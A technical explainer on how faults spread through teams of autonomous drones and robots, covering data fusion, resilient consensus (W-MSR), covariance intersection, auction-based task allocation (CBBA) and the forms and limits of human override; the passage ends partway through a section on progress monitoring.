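# Human override and the spread of faults in teams of autonomous machines

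## How autonomous teams share data and work, and where people can step in

An autonomous team is a group of machines that share what they sense, divide a job among themselves and do their parts without a person steering each one. The members may be drones, boats, driverless taxis, air-defence batteries or computer programs. A person usually watches over the team and can step in. Because each machine works partly from what the others send, a fault in one can spoil the work of the rest, and anyone trying to fix it has to find the faulty machine while the whole team keeps running.

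Searching a disaster area is a typical use for a team of drones. *TriSAR* (2026) argues for such teams because they can search, inspect damaged buildings and relay radio signals over more ground than a single aircraft can cover. Suppose four drones are looking for a missing hiker on a wooded hillside. One person, the operator, supervises them from the trailhead with a map on a screen and can override them. A team of four is ordinary for research. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) uses a search system called DroneResponse, whose display shows the flight paths of four drones.

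### The loop: sense, fuse, allocate, act, report

Each drone carries a camera and a satellite positioning receiver, and onboard software scans the video for human shapes. In DroneResponse, the drone switches from searching to following when the software detects a person with enough confidence.

One drone's view is narrow, so the team needs data fusion, which combines measurements or estimates from several sources into one. The result is the shared picture, a common estimate of what is where. Each detected object in it has a track, which is a running record of its position, motion and presumed identity. Identity can be hard to determine. If Drone 1 and Drone 2 both film a figure in a red jacket, the software has to determine whether they filmed one hiker or two. *Enhanced Multi-Target Tracking in Dynamic Environments* (2024) describes both possible errors: several sensors give the same label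 to different objects, or one object receives several labels.

In *PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026), a central program uses a crude rule to fuse scans from a simulated search-and-rescue team. For each patch of ground, the last report processed overwrites the earlier ones. The program does not average reports or give more weight to the more confident ones, so a bad scan processed after a good one replaces it. Patches that no robot has scanned lately keep their old values, but their confidence scores fall over time.

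Task allocation, the process of deciding which machine does which job, uses this picture. In the PA-SaR simulations, the central program places search tasks along the edge of the explored area and adds a higher-priority rescue task for every victim found. It assigns these tasks through a form of auction, a common method. Each robot then moves, avoids obstacles and reports what it has found or finished. The program makes new assignments as soon as a new victim is found, but responds to blocked paths and slow progress only after several such events.

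Reports from one round are used in the next, so an error in the shared picture usually spreads. On the hillside, a false sighting changes where the drones fly and therefore what they film, which changes the shared picture again.

### One coordinator or many

Someone has to choose where to fuse the data and allocate the tasks. In a central design, all four drones send their data to one program, perhaps on the operator's laptop, and it returns the assignments. In their survey *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems*, Karam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) write that such a planner has a global view, so it can weigh the needs and abilities of every robot at once. In simulations, Dimša and colleagues found that central allocation helped robots complete more of a search than information sharing did by itself. A central design also handles failures in one place. In the version that *Federated Single-Agent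 Robotics* (2026) uses for comparison, every failure goes straight to the coordinator, which tries again, gives the job to another robot or passes the problem to a human supervisor.

The drawback is that computation and radio traffic concentrate at one point, as Karam and colleagues note, and losing that point can affect the whole team. If the laptop at the trailhead freezes, four working drones receive no new assignments.

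In a distributed design, each drone keeps its own copy of the picture and chooses its own tasks, based on its sensors and the messages it receives from the others. No single breakdown can leave the team without a planner, and the team can grow more easily, but the copies can come to differ. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, simulated four robots visiting a set of targets while some of their messages were lost. When robots didn't receive word that a target was finished, they kept it on their lists and could visit it again. In a test that divided ten targets before any robot moved, two of the six methods reached a stable and workable division under every condition, while three others lost stability or broke down as the links got worse.

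Distributed fusion has a similar weakness. It is generally less accurate than central fusion, though more scalable, flexible and robust, according to *Exact and Approximate Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021). One reason is rumour propagation, or double counting, in which data that a machine has sent out circulates back to it (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*, 2023). Suppose Drone 1 tells Drone 2 of a possible hiker, Drone 2 tells Drone 3, and Drone 3 tells Drone 1. Unless the message identifies its origin, Drone 1's software counts its own sighting as a second, independent one. If uncorrected, the error makes estimates across the network wrong and overconfident (*Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations*, 2019). Designers can have the machines track exactly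 which information they already share, but this becomes cumbersome once messages can take many paths.

Many teams fall between the two designs. Karam and colleagues describe hierarchies in which leaders set tasks for other robots, with a person typically at the upper level giving broad guidance.

### Faults, failures and how they travel

Much of engineers' settled vocabulary for things going wrong comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). The paper distinguishes a fault (the cause), an error (the incorrect internal state it produces) and a failure (the moment when the service others receive is no longer correct). "Fault" and "failure" are mostly enough for tracing trouble through a team. A fault is a defect or wrong value inside a component, such as a stuck sensor or a bad setting. A failure is the point at which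 a machine or a team no longer does what it should.

Suppose Drone 2's compass is a few degrees off. This fault may do no harm for a while, and Avižienis and colleagues would call it dormant during that time. Then the camera picks up a figure, and the software uses the faulty heading to work out the figure's location, placing it in the wrong ravine. Once Drone 2 transmits that location, it has failed as a source of data for the other drones. For Drone 3, which receives the message, this failure is an external fault that can start the same sequence again, though a later report may overwrite the wrong location before any drone acts on it.

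Fault propagation is the spread of a fault's effects from one machine to others, and it can happen in three ways. The first is through wrong data, as when Drone 2's false location draws Drone 3 into an empty ravine. The second is through wrong assignments, as when Drone 4's battery gauge reads full though the battery is nearly flat, so the drone is assigned the most distant strip of hillside and never finishes it. The third is through physical or workload effects, as when Drone 1 stalls in a narrow gully and the other three must fly around it and search its strip as well as their own.

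The routes often connect. Cline, Macaranas and Farzan (2026), in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, point out that noisy sensors, weak motors and broken links slow a robot's work, and that the delay can lead to missed deadlines and idle machines elsewhere. An error can also gain authority each time an agent passes it on. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), which concerns teams of AI programs, calls this "propagation". For example, Drone 1's report of a "possible figure, poor light" may reach the fourth recipient as "hiker".

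Several machines can also fail together with nothing passing between them. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical engineering, defines common-cause failures as failures of multiple items, otherwise considered independent, that result from a single cause. For example, all four drones might carry the same outdated map that is missing a new power line. The *Common-Cause Failure* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, adds that the failures are not consequences of one another, which distinguishes them from failures that propagate.

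An operator watching four drones misbehave within a minute may not be able to tell whether a fault spread from one drone to the others or all four faults had the same cause. The remedies differ. Cutting off Drone 2 stops a false location from spreading, but it doesn't fix a bad map that the other three already hold. Adding a fifth drone with the same map doesn't help either. The IEC notes that common causes reduce the value of redundancy, that is, of having spares.

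### The operator's part

The operator on the hillside supervises the drones rather than flying them. Under this arrangement, called supervisory control, a person sets goals and monitors while machines carry out the work. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang distinguish a human "in the loop", who makes the plans and approves actions, from a human "on the loop", who supervises a system that makes and carries out its own decisions.

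An override is any human act that replaces or blocks a machine's decision, and it takes four main forms:

- A veto blocks an action before it starts. The operator refuses Drone 3's planned descent below the treetops. This works only if the software holds the action back until the operator has had a chance to answer.
- A stop breaks off an action under way. For an aircraft the word needs spelling out, since hovering, landing and cutting the motors have very different results.
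- Retasking gives the machine another job and leaves the flying to it. The operator moves Drone 3 to the next ravine.
- Direct control puts the steering in human hands. It allows the finest correction and takes the most attention, at the expense of the other three drones.

Real interfaces mix automatic and manual control. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a search system in which software normally assigns the sub-areas, but the operator can reassign them by hand or open one drone's camera view and fly that drone manually.

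An override can do damage if the operator gives an unclear order or loses track of which way a distant drone is facing. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) notes that when gestures control a whole swarm, one misread command may move several drones at once. It proposes pairing one operator with one drone and treating each command as a request. The drone's software checks the request against terrain, nearby aircraft and flight limits, then carries it out, shortens it or rejects it. The software also blocks the movement if its information about neighbouring drones is too old. These checks are a sensible protection against careless orders, but they can block a correct order when the data is wrong. For example, if a false obstacle in the terrain model sent the drone the wrong way, it can also block the order that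 would bring the drone back.

### What every override needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer must have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and fitting intentions. They call a malfunctioning stop button a "pseudo-option" because it only seems to give the overseer influence. In a team of machines, stopping one in practice requires five things, any of which may be missing: notice of the problem, time, a working link, the authority to act, and a machine that carries out the order.

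Noticing a fault is hard because the operator is looking at the shared map, not the hillside. If Drone 2's compass is off, the map shows the figure in the wrong ravine but still looks normal. The operator needs an independent check, such as comparing the video with the terrain. To help with this, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang redesigned their display to put the relevant video frames beside the explanation of what a drone was doing. The need was clear from an early exercise in which 26 students watched recordings of simulated missions, and 83% could not understand or validate all the events that happened at the same time. One of the staged errors was a drone that mistook a ball for a person and began to follow it.

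Software can help give notice. Cline and colleagues' monitor tracks how fast a robot's task is progressing, rather than the condition of its individual parts. A robot that falls behind is first treated as suspect, and the task allocator gives preference to healthier substitutes if there are any. Only a confirmed fault can bar the robot from critical tasks. But detection slows when progress reports stop arriving.

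An operator has less time for each robot as the team grows. Research on supervisory control, summarized in *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), ties the number of robots one person can handle to how long a robot can go without attention compared with how long it takes to attend to it. If each of the four drones on the hillside can fly alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of help, one operator can keep them all going. But if a fault makes them all need help in the same minute, the operator can't keep up, even though any one of them would have been manageable alone. Software agents can leave people even less room to step in. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, cites an international scientific assessment's finding that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when AI agents go wrong.

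The link must carry the order to the right machine, and a hill between the trailhead and Drone 4 may block it. The operator's authority depends on how the team is organised. The operator may be free to redirect one drone but need a search leader's consent to ground all four. The drone must also be able to respond, and a fault in its flight computer may prevent that. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it. An operator who is responsible for four drones but can reach only three is in that position.

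### When no order comes

Designers also have to choose a machine's fallback state, which is what it does without a usable order when it is unsure, loses contact or detects a fault. The drones in DroneResponse fly back to their launch point if the battery runs low or the signal drops, unless someone has told them to land at the nearest prepared pad. Nelson and colleagues' drones can break off a manoeuvre and hover, or return to a recorded safe position. The robots in PA-SaR can wait when their backup planner finds no acceptable move.

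Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between systems whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all halts (fail-halt) and all minor (fail-safe). A halt is minor only if the surroundings allow it, so stopping is not always the cautious choice. A drone that hovers in the gully uses up its battery and blocks the way. If the radio mast at the trailhead goes down, all four drones lose contact together and may all head for the same launch point, as each was designed to do. This common cause then creates a traffic problem while the operator has no link with which to sort it out.

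The same questions apply to every case below, whether the machines are laboratory robots, missile batteries or taxis. How did the fault begin, and was it in one machine or in something they all shared? Did it spread through data, through assignments, or through physical and workload effects? Who could intervene, by which form of override, and which of the five requirements was missing? What did people change afterwards? Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which halts or corrects a single output, from a slower kind that redesigns the system or the organisation around it. The last question concerns the slower kind, which is often the only kind still possible after the machines have stopped operating.

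## A faulty sensor in a network that averages its readings

Control engineers have a simple model of how a wrong value spreads through shared data. Each machine holds a number, such as an estimate of an object's position, and repeatedly replaces it with an average of its own number and those of its neighbours, the machines it receives data from. This procedure, called linear consensus, lets teams without a central computer pool sensor readings or agree on a direction of travel.

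In symbols, xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t), where xᵢ(t) is machine i's value in round t. The sum runs over machine i and its neighbours, and the weights wᵢⱼ are positive and add to 1. The new value therefore lies between the lowest and highest of the values being averaged. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) explain in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* that a fixed network following this rule settles on one value if and only if at least one machine's information can reach all the others, directly or through relays.

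### One stuck reading

Suppose a fifth drone joins the four on the hillside. All five estimate how far east of the trailhead the hiker is. Each drone receives the others' estimates and gives all five values equal weight. Four read about 100 m, but the fifth has a stuck sensor, transmits 200 m in every round and never updates its estimate.

If four healthy drones read 100 m and a faulty fifth stays at 200 m, the first average is (4 × 100 + 200) / 5 = 120 m, which may still be close enough to find someone. In the second round the healthy drones start from 120 m and the fifth is still at 200 m, so the average rises to 136 m. If g is the healthy drones' common value, each round changes it to 0.8g + 40, and only 200 is left unchanged by this formula. The gap to 200 m shrinks by a fifth every round and falls below one metre after 21 rounds.

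| Round | Healthy drones if the fifth starts at 200 m but then updates | Healthy drones if the fifth is stuck at 200 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 m | 120 m |
| 2 | 120 m | 136 m |
| 5 | 120 m | 167 m |
| 10 | 120 m | 189 m |
| 20 | 120 m | 199 m |

The damage comes more from the missing updates than from the size of the error. A drone that starts with a bad reading and then follows the rule shifts the result by only 20 m. A stuck drone takes in nothing from the others, so it is the only machine whose information can reach the whole team, and the team can only settle on its value. LeBlanc and colleagues note that a single machine can bring a whole network to any value by holding its own constant. Adding healthy drones only delays this. With 99 healthy drones and one stuck, the gap between their value and the stuck one still closes by one per cent a round.

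### Discarding the extremes

LeBlanc and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced, or W-MSR. The designer first chooses F, the number of faulty machines that the team should tolerate. In every round each drone then does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values strictly higher than its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the values strictly lower than its own.
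3. It averages whatever remains, together with its own value, which it never discards.

The drone doesn't need to know which neighbour is faulty, or how the rest of the network is connected.

Suppose the healthy drones read 98, 99, 101 and 102 m, the fifth is stuck at 200 m, and F is 1. All four healthy drones discard the 200. Three of them also discard the 98, a good reading, because it is the lowest. The four settle at about 100.7 m, although their readings average 100 m. The error is small here, but it grows with F. Now suppose F is 2, with two drones stuck at 200 m and the other three reading 98, 100 and 102 m. The healthy drones end at 102 m, the highest of their own readings. No resilient algorithm can guarantee the true average, according to *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022). W-MSR guarantees only that the healthy machines will agree on a value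 within the range of their own starting values.

Even this guarantee depends on the links. LeBlanc and colleagues call a network (r, s)-robust if, for every pair of non-empty groups of machines with no member in common, at least one of these conditions holds:

- every machine in the first group has at least r neighbours outside that group;
- every machine in the second group has at least r neighbours outside that group;
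- the two groups together contain at least s machines that have at least r neighbours outside their own group.

If at most F machines in the whole network are faulty, and each sends the same value to all its neighbours, W-MSR works for every choice of starting values if and only if the network is (F+1, F+1)-robust. Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022), in *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, verified the algorithm's correctness with Coq, a program that checks proofs. Tolerating one stuck drone requires a (2, 2)-robust network. Five fully linked drones form a (3, 3)-robust network, so they could tolerate two stuck drones.

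A designer may instead want to allow up to F faulty machines among the neighbours of each healthy one, which can add up to many more than F in total. The network can then tolerate these faults if, of any two separate groups of machines, at least one contains a machine with 2F+1 or more neighbours outside its group. LeBlanc and colleagues show that 2F such neighbours are not always enough.

Counting links is not a substitute for this definition. In one of LeBlanc and colleagues' examples, eight machines form two groups of four. Each machine hears the three others in its group and two in the opposite group, and F is 2. If one group of drones starts at 100 m and the other at 110 m, each drone discards the two values from the other group because they are the extremes. The groups never agree, although every drone has five neighbours and none is faulty.

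Every machine in an (F+1, F+1)-robust network must receive readings from at least 2F others. A designer can safely add a machine by linking it to at least 2F+1 existing members. *Competition-Based Resilience* points out that testing an arbitrary large network for robustness takes too much computation to be practical. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) treats the demanding link condition as the trade-off for an algorithm that needs little computation to run. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, reduce the number of direct links needed by letting machines relay values over several hops.

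Where links are too sparse for W-MSR, *Competition-Based Resilience* favours a rule under which each machine keeps some weight on its own original reading. If the healthy drones on the hillside give their original readings half the weight, they settle at about 117 m instead of 200 m. But machines that start with different readings never quite agree under this rule.

W-MSR also has weaknesses that extra links don't fix. A stuck value inside the healthy range looks normal, and in LeBlanc and colleagues' simulation of 14 machines, a single faulty one could still steer the group to any value within that range. Map positions are harder to filter because they have two or three coordinates, and *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds* (2026) notes that filtering each coordinate separately does not generally keep the result among the healthy estimates.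 If the healthy drones all place the hiker along a diagonal ridge, the filter could combine an easting from one end with a northing from the other and put the hiker in the valley. The filter also needs several machines estimating the same quantity, so it can't check a number that only one drone supplies, such as its bid for a task.

### Counting one sighting twice

Double counting mainly corrupts the team's confidence in its estimates. Fusion software usually attaches a variance to each estimate, which is the estimate's expected squared error. To fuse independent estimates, it adds the inverses of their variances to get the inverse of the fused variance. Two independent estimates of variance 4 give 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so the fused variance is 2.

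If the first drone's estimate then returns through a third drone with no record of its origin, the software fuses it again, gets 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and reports a variance of 4/3. No drone has measured anything new, and the fused estimate is slightly worse, with a true variance of about 2.2, because the first drone's sighting now counts twice. After ten such returns, the software reports a variance of 0.33, while the true figure is about 3.4. By then the fused estimate depends almost entirely on the first drone's sighting, much as the stuck drone's value took over the average.

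Simon Julier, a computer scientist at University College London, reviews ways to avoid double counting in a set of lecture slides (Julier, *Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion*). If every machine broadcasts its raw observations to every other, no observation is counted twice, but this takes enormous bandwidth and all the links must work all the time. A master machine can subtract the information it has already sent out, but if it fails, so does the whole network. Tracking shared information link by link works only if a single path joins any two machines, which leaves no spare route when a link breaks. Teams of moving drones tend to form networks with loops, where no scheme using only local information can produce both an optimal estimate and an accurate measure of its uncertainty.

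Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann gave up optimality in their method, covariance intersection. It combines two estimates with variances P₁ and P₂ into one with variance P by the formula 1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂, where ω is a number between 0 and 1, usually chosen to make P as small as possible. The estimated values are weighted in proportion to the two terms on the right. For positions in two or three dimensions, covariance matrices replace the variances. Because ω and 1 − ω add to 1, the formula never counts more than one estimate's worth of information. For example, combining two estimates of variance 4 gives a variance of 4, and combining the result with one of them again still gives 4.

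In the same example, if the two estimates are in fact independent, covariance intersection gives a variance of 4 when the drones could have had 2. *State Estimation* (2026) attributes this pessimism to the method treating all data as fully correlated. The method does better when the drones are accurate in different directions. Say one drone has a variance of 1 east–west and 16 north–south, and another has the reverse. Covariance intersection then gives about 1.9 in both directions, against 0.9 for independent fusion. *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* (Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues) proves that covariance intersection gives the best possible bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown, though not necessarily for three or more.

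Covariance intersection does not protect against a stuck sensor, because it uses each reported variance without checking it. If the stuck drone reports 200 m with a variance of 1 and a healthy one reports 100 m with a variance of 4, the combination with the smallest variance is the stuck drone's 200 m. This could easily happen, since a stuck reading has no scatter and can look very precise.

### Robots that misreport

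*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) describes a physical test of a filter for wrong reports. The test used 24 small wheeled robots on a square floor, 1.9 m on each side, covered in black and white tiles. The robots wandered with sensors pointed at the floor and had to agree on the share of white tiles, which was 25%. Depending on the run, none, three, six or nine of them always reported 0%. The team had seen how this fault can arise by accident, when wheels spin in place on a black tile, a loose screw leaves the sensor at the wrong height, or crashed software leaves the estimate at its initial zero.

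The robots kept their common record on a blockchain, a ledger that every robot stores and no single robot can rewrite. A program on the ledger charged a robot 40 tokens to submit an estimate. Once it had as many estimates as there were robots, it averaged them. In later rounds it discarded estimates too far from the current average, refunded the robots whose estimates it accepted, and shared the forfeited tokens among them. All robots also received a small allowance at ever longer intervals. Robots that kept reporting 0% therefore ran short of tokens and could rarely submit estimates.

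With nine of the 24 robots misreporting, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points over five physical runs. A plain average of 15 correct reports and nine zeros would be off by about 9.4 points. The robots took longer to agree when more of them misreported. In a long simulation, two honest robots earned far fewer tokens than the rest because their early estimates had been poor. Five runs per setting is a small sample, but 20 simulated runs per setting gave similar results.

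The filter's weak point is that it judges new reports against the team's current belief. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, tested it in simulated swarms that robots could join at any time. When half of the initial robots misreported, they dragged the shared estimate towards zero. Honest robots that joined later could not bring it back, because the filter rejected their correct reports as outliers. Robots that reported 9 points below the current average also slipped through, just inside a limit of 10. (The 2023 paper gives the limit as 20 points, but the smaller figure fits its results better: with nine robots at zero the first average would be about 16%, and a 20-point limit would have let the zeros in.)

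Zakir and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a vote. Each voting robot submitted a list of suspects, and any robot named on at least half of the lists had to leave. Newcomers could vote only after contributing a set number of valid estimates. Requiring ten instead of one reduced wrongful expulsions. Against the subtler misreporting, though, about a third of the swarm remained faulty.

Another way is to judge the sender by evidence from outside the message. In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust*, Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues (2026) had five honest robots agree on a heading while three hostile robots posed as nine. False senders outnumbered honest ones, so a filter that relies on an honest majority could not be guaranteed to work. Each robot examined the physical properties of the radio signals it received and ignored a sender until repeated tests showed,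 at a chosen level of confidence, that it was probably genuine. Over 35 recorded trials, this method never admitted a false message, and the honest robots always agreed on a heading within the range of their own initial headings. On the same recordings, an earlier trust-based method admitted an average of 70 false messages per trial, and the robots ended outside that range every time.

This caution takes time, because the robots needed about 40 signal samples per link to classify every sender correctly. The signal test is also designed to catch impostors, so it would pass a drone with a stuck sensor, which transmits from its own radio under its own name. Catching that drone would take a different detector.

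### When every drone agrees on the wrong value

After 21 rounds of plain averaging, the five drones' estimates of the hiker's position appear on the operator's map within a metre of one another, but 100 m from the right spot. Most people would take that agreement as strong confirmation. At the start, the screen would have shown four values near 100 and an obvious outlier at 200. Averaging removes the disagreement that could have alerted the operator to the fault.

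Evidence of the fault remains if someone keeps it. The healthy drones' sensors still read 100 m, so a display that put each drone's raw reading beside the agreed value would show the gap. Software can also check for such gaps. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends checking continually whether errors are larger than the stated uncertainty allows, and treating a persistent mismatch as a sign that the model has missed something. Strobel and colleagues' ledger keeps every submitted estimate with its sender, and investigators can recover it from any one surviving robot. *Who Went Where When on the Lunar Surface* (2026) addresses the harder problem of working out afterwards which of several rovers supplied false data. It finds that methods which reject individual bad measurements are vulnerable to a self-consistent false track.

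Suppose the operator does notice, and resets Drone 1 to 100 m. If Drone 1 then goes back to averaging, the healthy drones drop to 180 m in the next round and climb back towards 200 m. If the operator holds Drone 1 at 100 m, the other three healthy drones settle at 150 m, halfway between Drone 1 and the stuck drone. The correction works only once the operator also removes the stuck drone from the average, which requires identifying it.

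With W-MSR the stuck drone would have done less harm, but the team is also harder to correct. If all five drones have settled on a wrong value for some other reason, such as a shared outdated map, and only one is corrected, the others discard its value as an outlier. Usevitch and Panagou (2018), in *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values*, prove that at least F+1 machines must hold the new value before the rest can be sure to adopt it. Their condition for guaranteed success is stricter, requiring every group of uncorrected machines to include one with at least 2F+1 neighbours outside the group. For five fully linked drones and F = 1, that means correcting three, which allows for one of the three being faulty. They also show that the requirement can be relaxed slightly if some machines are secured well enough to count as trusted.

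A mistaken correction spreads in the same way. If all five drones are healthy but the operator misreads the map and holds Drone 1 at 150 m, plain averaging brings the whole team to 150 m. W-MSR with F = 1 would block that mistake, but not if the operator has learned to hold two drones at once to get past the filter. Releasing the drones later doesn't correct the error, because by then all five have overwritten their own estimates with 150 m and the average stays there. The operator has to restart the averaging from fresh sensor readings.

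## A faulty robot in a team that divides its own work

When drones divide up a search, each one reports how well it could do a job, and the filters for shared readings can't check that report. A faulty drone can therefore be assigned work that it can't finish, and the healthy drones rearrange their own work around it.

### Bidding for bundles

A team without a central planner can divide its work by holding an auction with no auctioneer. The standard method is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, or CBBA, which Choi, Brunet and How introduced in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (2009). It is still in use. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) applies a modified version to satellites, and *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) compares a newer method against CBBA.

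The robots repeat three steps:

1. Each robot builds a bundle, which is an ordered list of tasks it wants. It works out how much each open task would add to its total score, given the tasks already in the bundle, and ignores any task for which it can't beat the highest bid so far. It adds the best of the rest and starts again, until the bundle is full or there is nothing left that it can win.
2. Neighbouring robots exchange their records of the highest bid for each task, the robot that made it and how recent the information is. The higher bid wins, and a fixed rule settles ties.
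3. A robot that has lost a task drops it, along with every task it added later. It had worked out those later bids on the assumption that it would also be doing the lost task, so it has to calculate them again.

A bid is the task's marginal score. If robot i's planned route pᵢ is worth S(pᵢ), its bid for task j is

cᵢⱼ = maxₙ S(pᵢ with j inserted at position n) − S(pᵢ).

The robot tries every position n in its route and keeps the best one.

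Agreement is certain only if the scores have diminishing returns, meaning that a task never becomes worth more to a robot because it has taken on other tasks. *An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols* (Mirzaei and Esposito, 2014) gives a small example of what can happen otherwise. Robot 1 bids 10 for task A and then 30 for task C, which is worth more to it once it has A. Robot 2 bids 10 for C and then 20 for A. When they exchange bids, each robot loses the first task in its bundle and so drops everything, and the next round begins with the same bids. Two neighbouring ravines could easily produce such scores, because a drone already flying to one can search the other with little extra effort. The satellite scheduler uses bid warping, which caps each announced bid at the lowest earlier one in the bundle, so that bids can't rise.

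If returns diminish and the network is fixed and connected, the number of rounds needed is at most the number of tasks multiplied by the greatest number of hops between any two robots.

Choi and colleagues also prove that the total score is at least half of the best possible. In the simplest case, each robot can take only one task, and the auction gives the same result as a planner who repeatedly picks the highest-scoring pair of robot and task still available. Each pick uses up one robot and one task, so it rules out at most two pairs from the best division, and neither of those can score more than the pick. The best division's total is therefore at most twice the auction's. Suppose Drone 1 scores 10 for ravine A and 9 for ravine B, while Drone 2 scores 9 for A and 0 for B. The auction sends Drone 1 to A and Drone 2 to B, for a total of 10. Swapping the two drones would have scored 18.

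Neither guarantee covers whether the bids are accurate. If a bid is wrong, the robots still agree on who does what, but the total value is guaranteed to be at least half of the best possible only as measured by the bids, including the wrong one.

### A false bid

The four original drones on the hillside have three areas left to search: a far strip, a gully and a ridge. They can all communicate with one another. Drone 4 is closest to the far strip, but its battery is nearly flat and its gauge is stuck at full. It has only enough charge to search the near edge, which is worth 2, but its software calculates a bid of 10 because the gauge reads full.

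The other drones have no faults. Drone 3 bids 7 for the far strip. The gully is worth 4 to Drone 3 if it already has the far strip, and 6 if it doesn't. Drone 2 bids 5 for the gully. The ridge is worth 3 to Drone 2 if it already has the gully, and 4 if it doesn't. Drone 1 bids 3.5 for the ridge.

In the first round, Drone 3 loses the far strip to Drone 4's bid of 10 and drops the gully as well. Drone 2 keeps the gully but loses the ridge to Drone 1. In the second round, Drone 3 no longer plans around the far strip, so it bids 6 for the gully and takes it from Drone 2. In the third, Drone 2 bids 4 for the ridge and takes it from Drone 1, and nothing changes after that.

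| Area | Winner if the gauge works | Winner if the gauge is stuck at full |
|---|---|---|
| Far strip | Drone 3, bidding 7 | Drone 4, bidding 10 (true worth 2) |
| Gully | Drone 2, bidding 5 | Drone 3, bidding 6 |
| Ridge | Drone 1, bidding 3.5 | Drone 2, bidding 4 |
| Total of the winning bids | 15.5 | 20 |
| True total | 15.5 | 12 |

One bad gauge has changed the work of all four drones and left Drone 1 with nothing to do. The resulting plan looks better on the operator's screen than the sound one because its bids have a higher total.

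The fault also spreads faster than the stuck position reading, which needed 21 rounds of averaging to take over the team. An auction keeps the highest bid and discards the rest, so the false 10 displaces the correct 7 in a single exchange. Errors that lower a bid do much less damage. If Drone 4's gauge were stuck at empty, the drone would bid almost nothing and the others would divide the work sensibly without it. An auction therefore tends to select errors that raise a bid, and a larger team is more likely to have one.

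Drone 4 flies out and comes down about a fifth of the way through the strip. It doesn't turn back in time because the automatic return for a low battery relies on the same gauge. The other drones' records still assign the far strip to Drone 4 with a bid of 10, so Drone 3 can't win it with a bid of 7. CBBA has no step that checks whether the winner did the work, so a person or another piece of software has to cancel the bid. By then Drone 3 may have flown to the gully and used part of its battery, leaving the far strip worth perhaps 5 to it.

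### When work keeps changing hands

Cancelling the bid once may not be enough. If Drone 4's radio and software still work after the landing, it can read a full battery again, bid 10 again and win the strip back even though it can't take off.

An intermittent fault is even harder on the healthy drones. Suppose Drone 4 is still in the air and its gauge is loose, so the reading switches between full and the true level every four minutes. Each time the gauge reads full, the team switches to the assignments in the right-hand column of the table, and it switches back when the gauge shows the true level. Drone 3 heads for the far strip, turns towards the gully, and turns again. If the two areas are six minutes' flight from each other and from the starting point, Drone 3 never reaches either. Drone 2 turns back and forth between the gully and the ridge in the same way. Both drones' batteries run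 down, so their own bids eventually fall too.

CBBA lets a robot bid again for a lost task whenever its marginal score rises above the winning bid. Mirzaei and Esposito tested a looser rule that let robots keep bidding for tasks they had lost, and found cases where the team never agreed. They were considering misconfigured or malicious robots, but a robot that keeps making new high bids because of a faulty sensor could have much the same effect.

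One remedy is to penalise changes in assignment. Cline and colleagues do this in a central program that assigns tasks by minimising an objective function. They add the term λ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖₁, where aₜ lists the current assignments, aₜ₋₁ lists the previous ones, and λ is the penalty for each changed entry. Moving one task from one robot to another changes two entries, so it adds 2λ.

With the scores above, a λ of 1 would still let Drone 4 take the far strip with its false bid, because the apparent gain of 3 exceeds the charge of 2. But it would prevent the knock-on changes, since moving the gully gains only 1 and moving the ridge only 0.5. A λ of 2 would block the false bid too. A λ of 3, however, would also block a correction. If Drone 4 already held the strip when its gauge recovered, handing the strip to Drone 3 would gain 5 but incur a charge of 6, so the team would leave the strip with a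 drone that can't search it.

### Watching progress

The charge limits the disturbance but doesn't identify the faulty robot. To find it, Cline and colleagues monitor how much of its task each robot has completed, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a search strip, this could be the area covered divided by the area planned. The scale works for robots with different motors and sensors. The monitor complements checks on individual parts.

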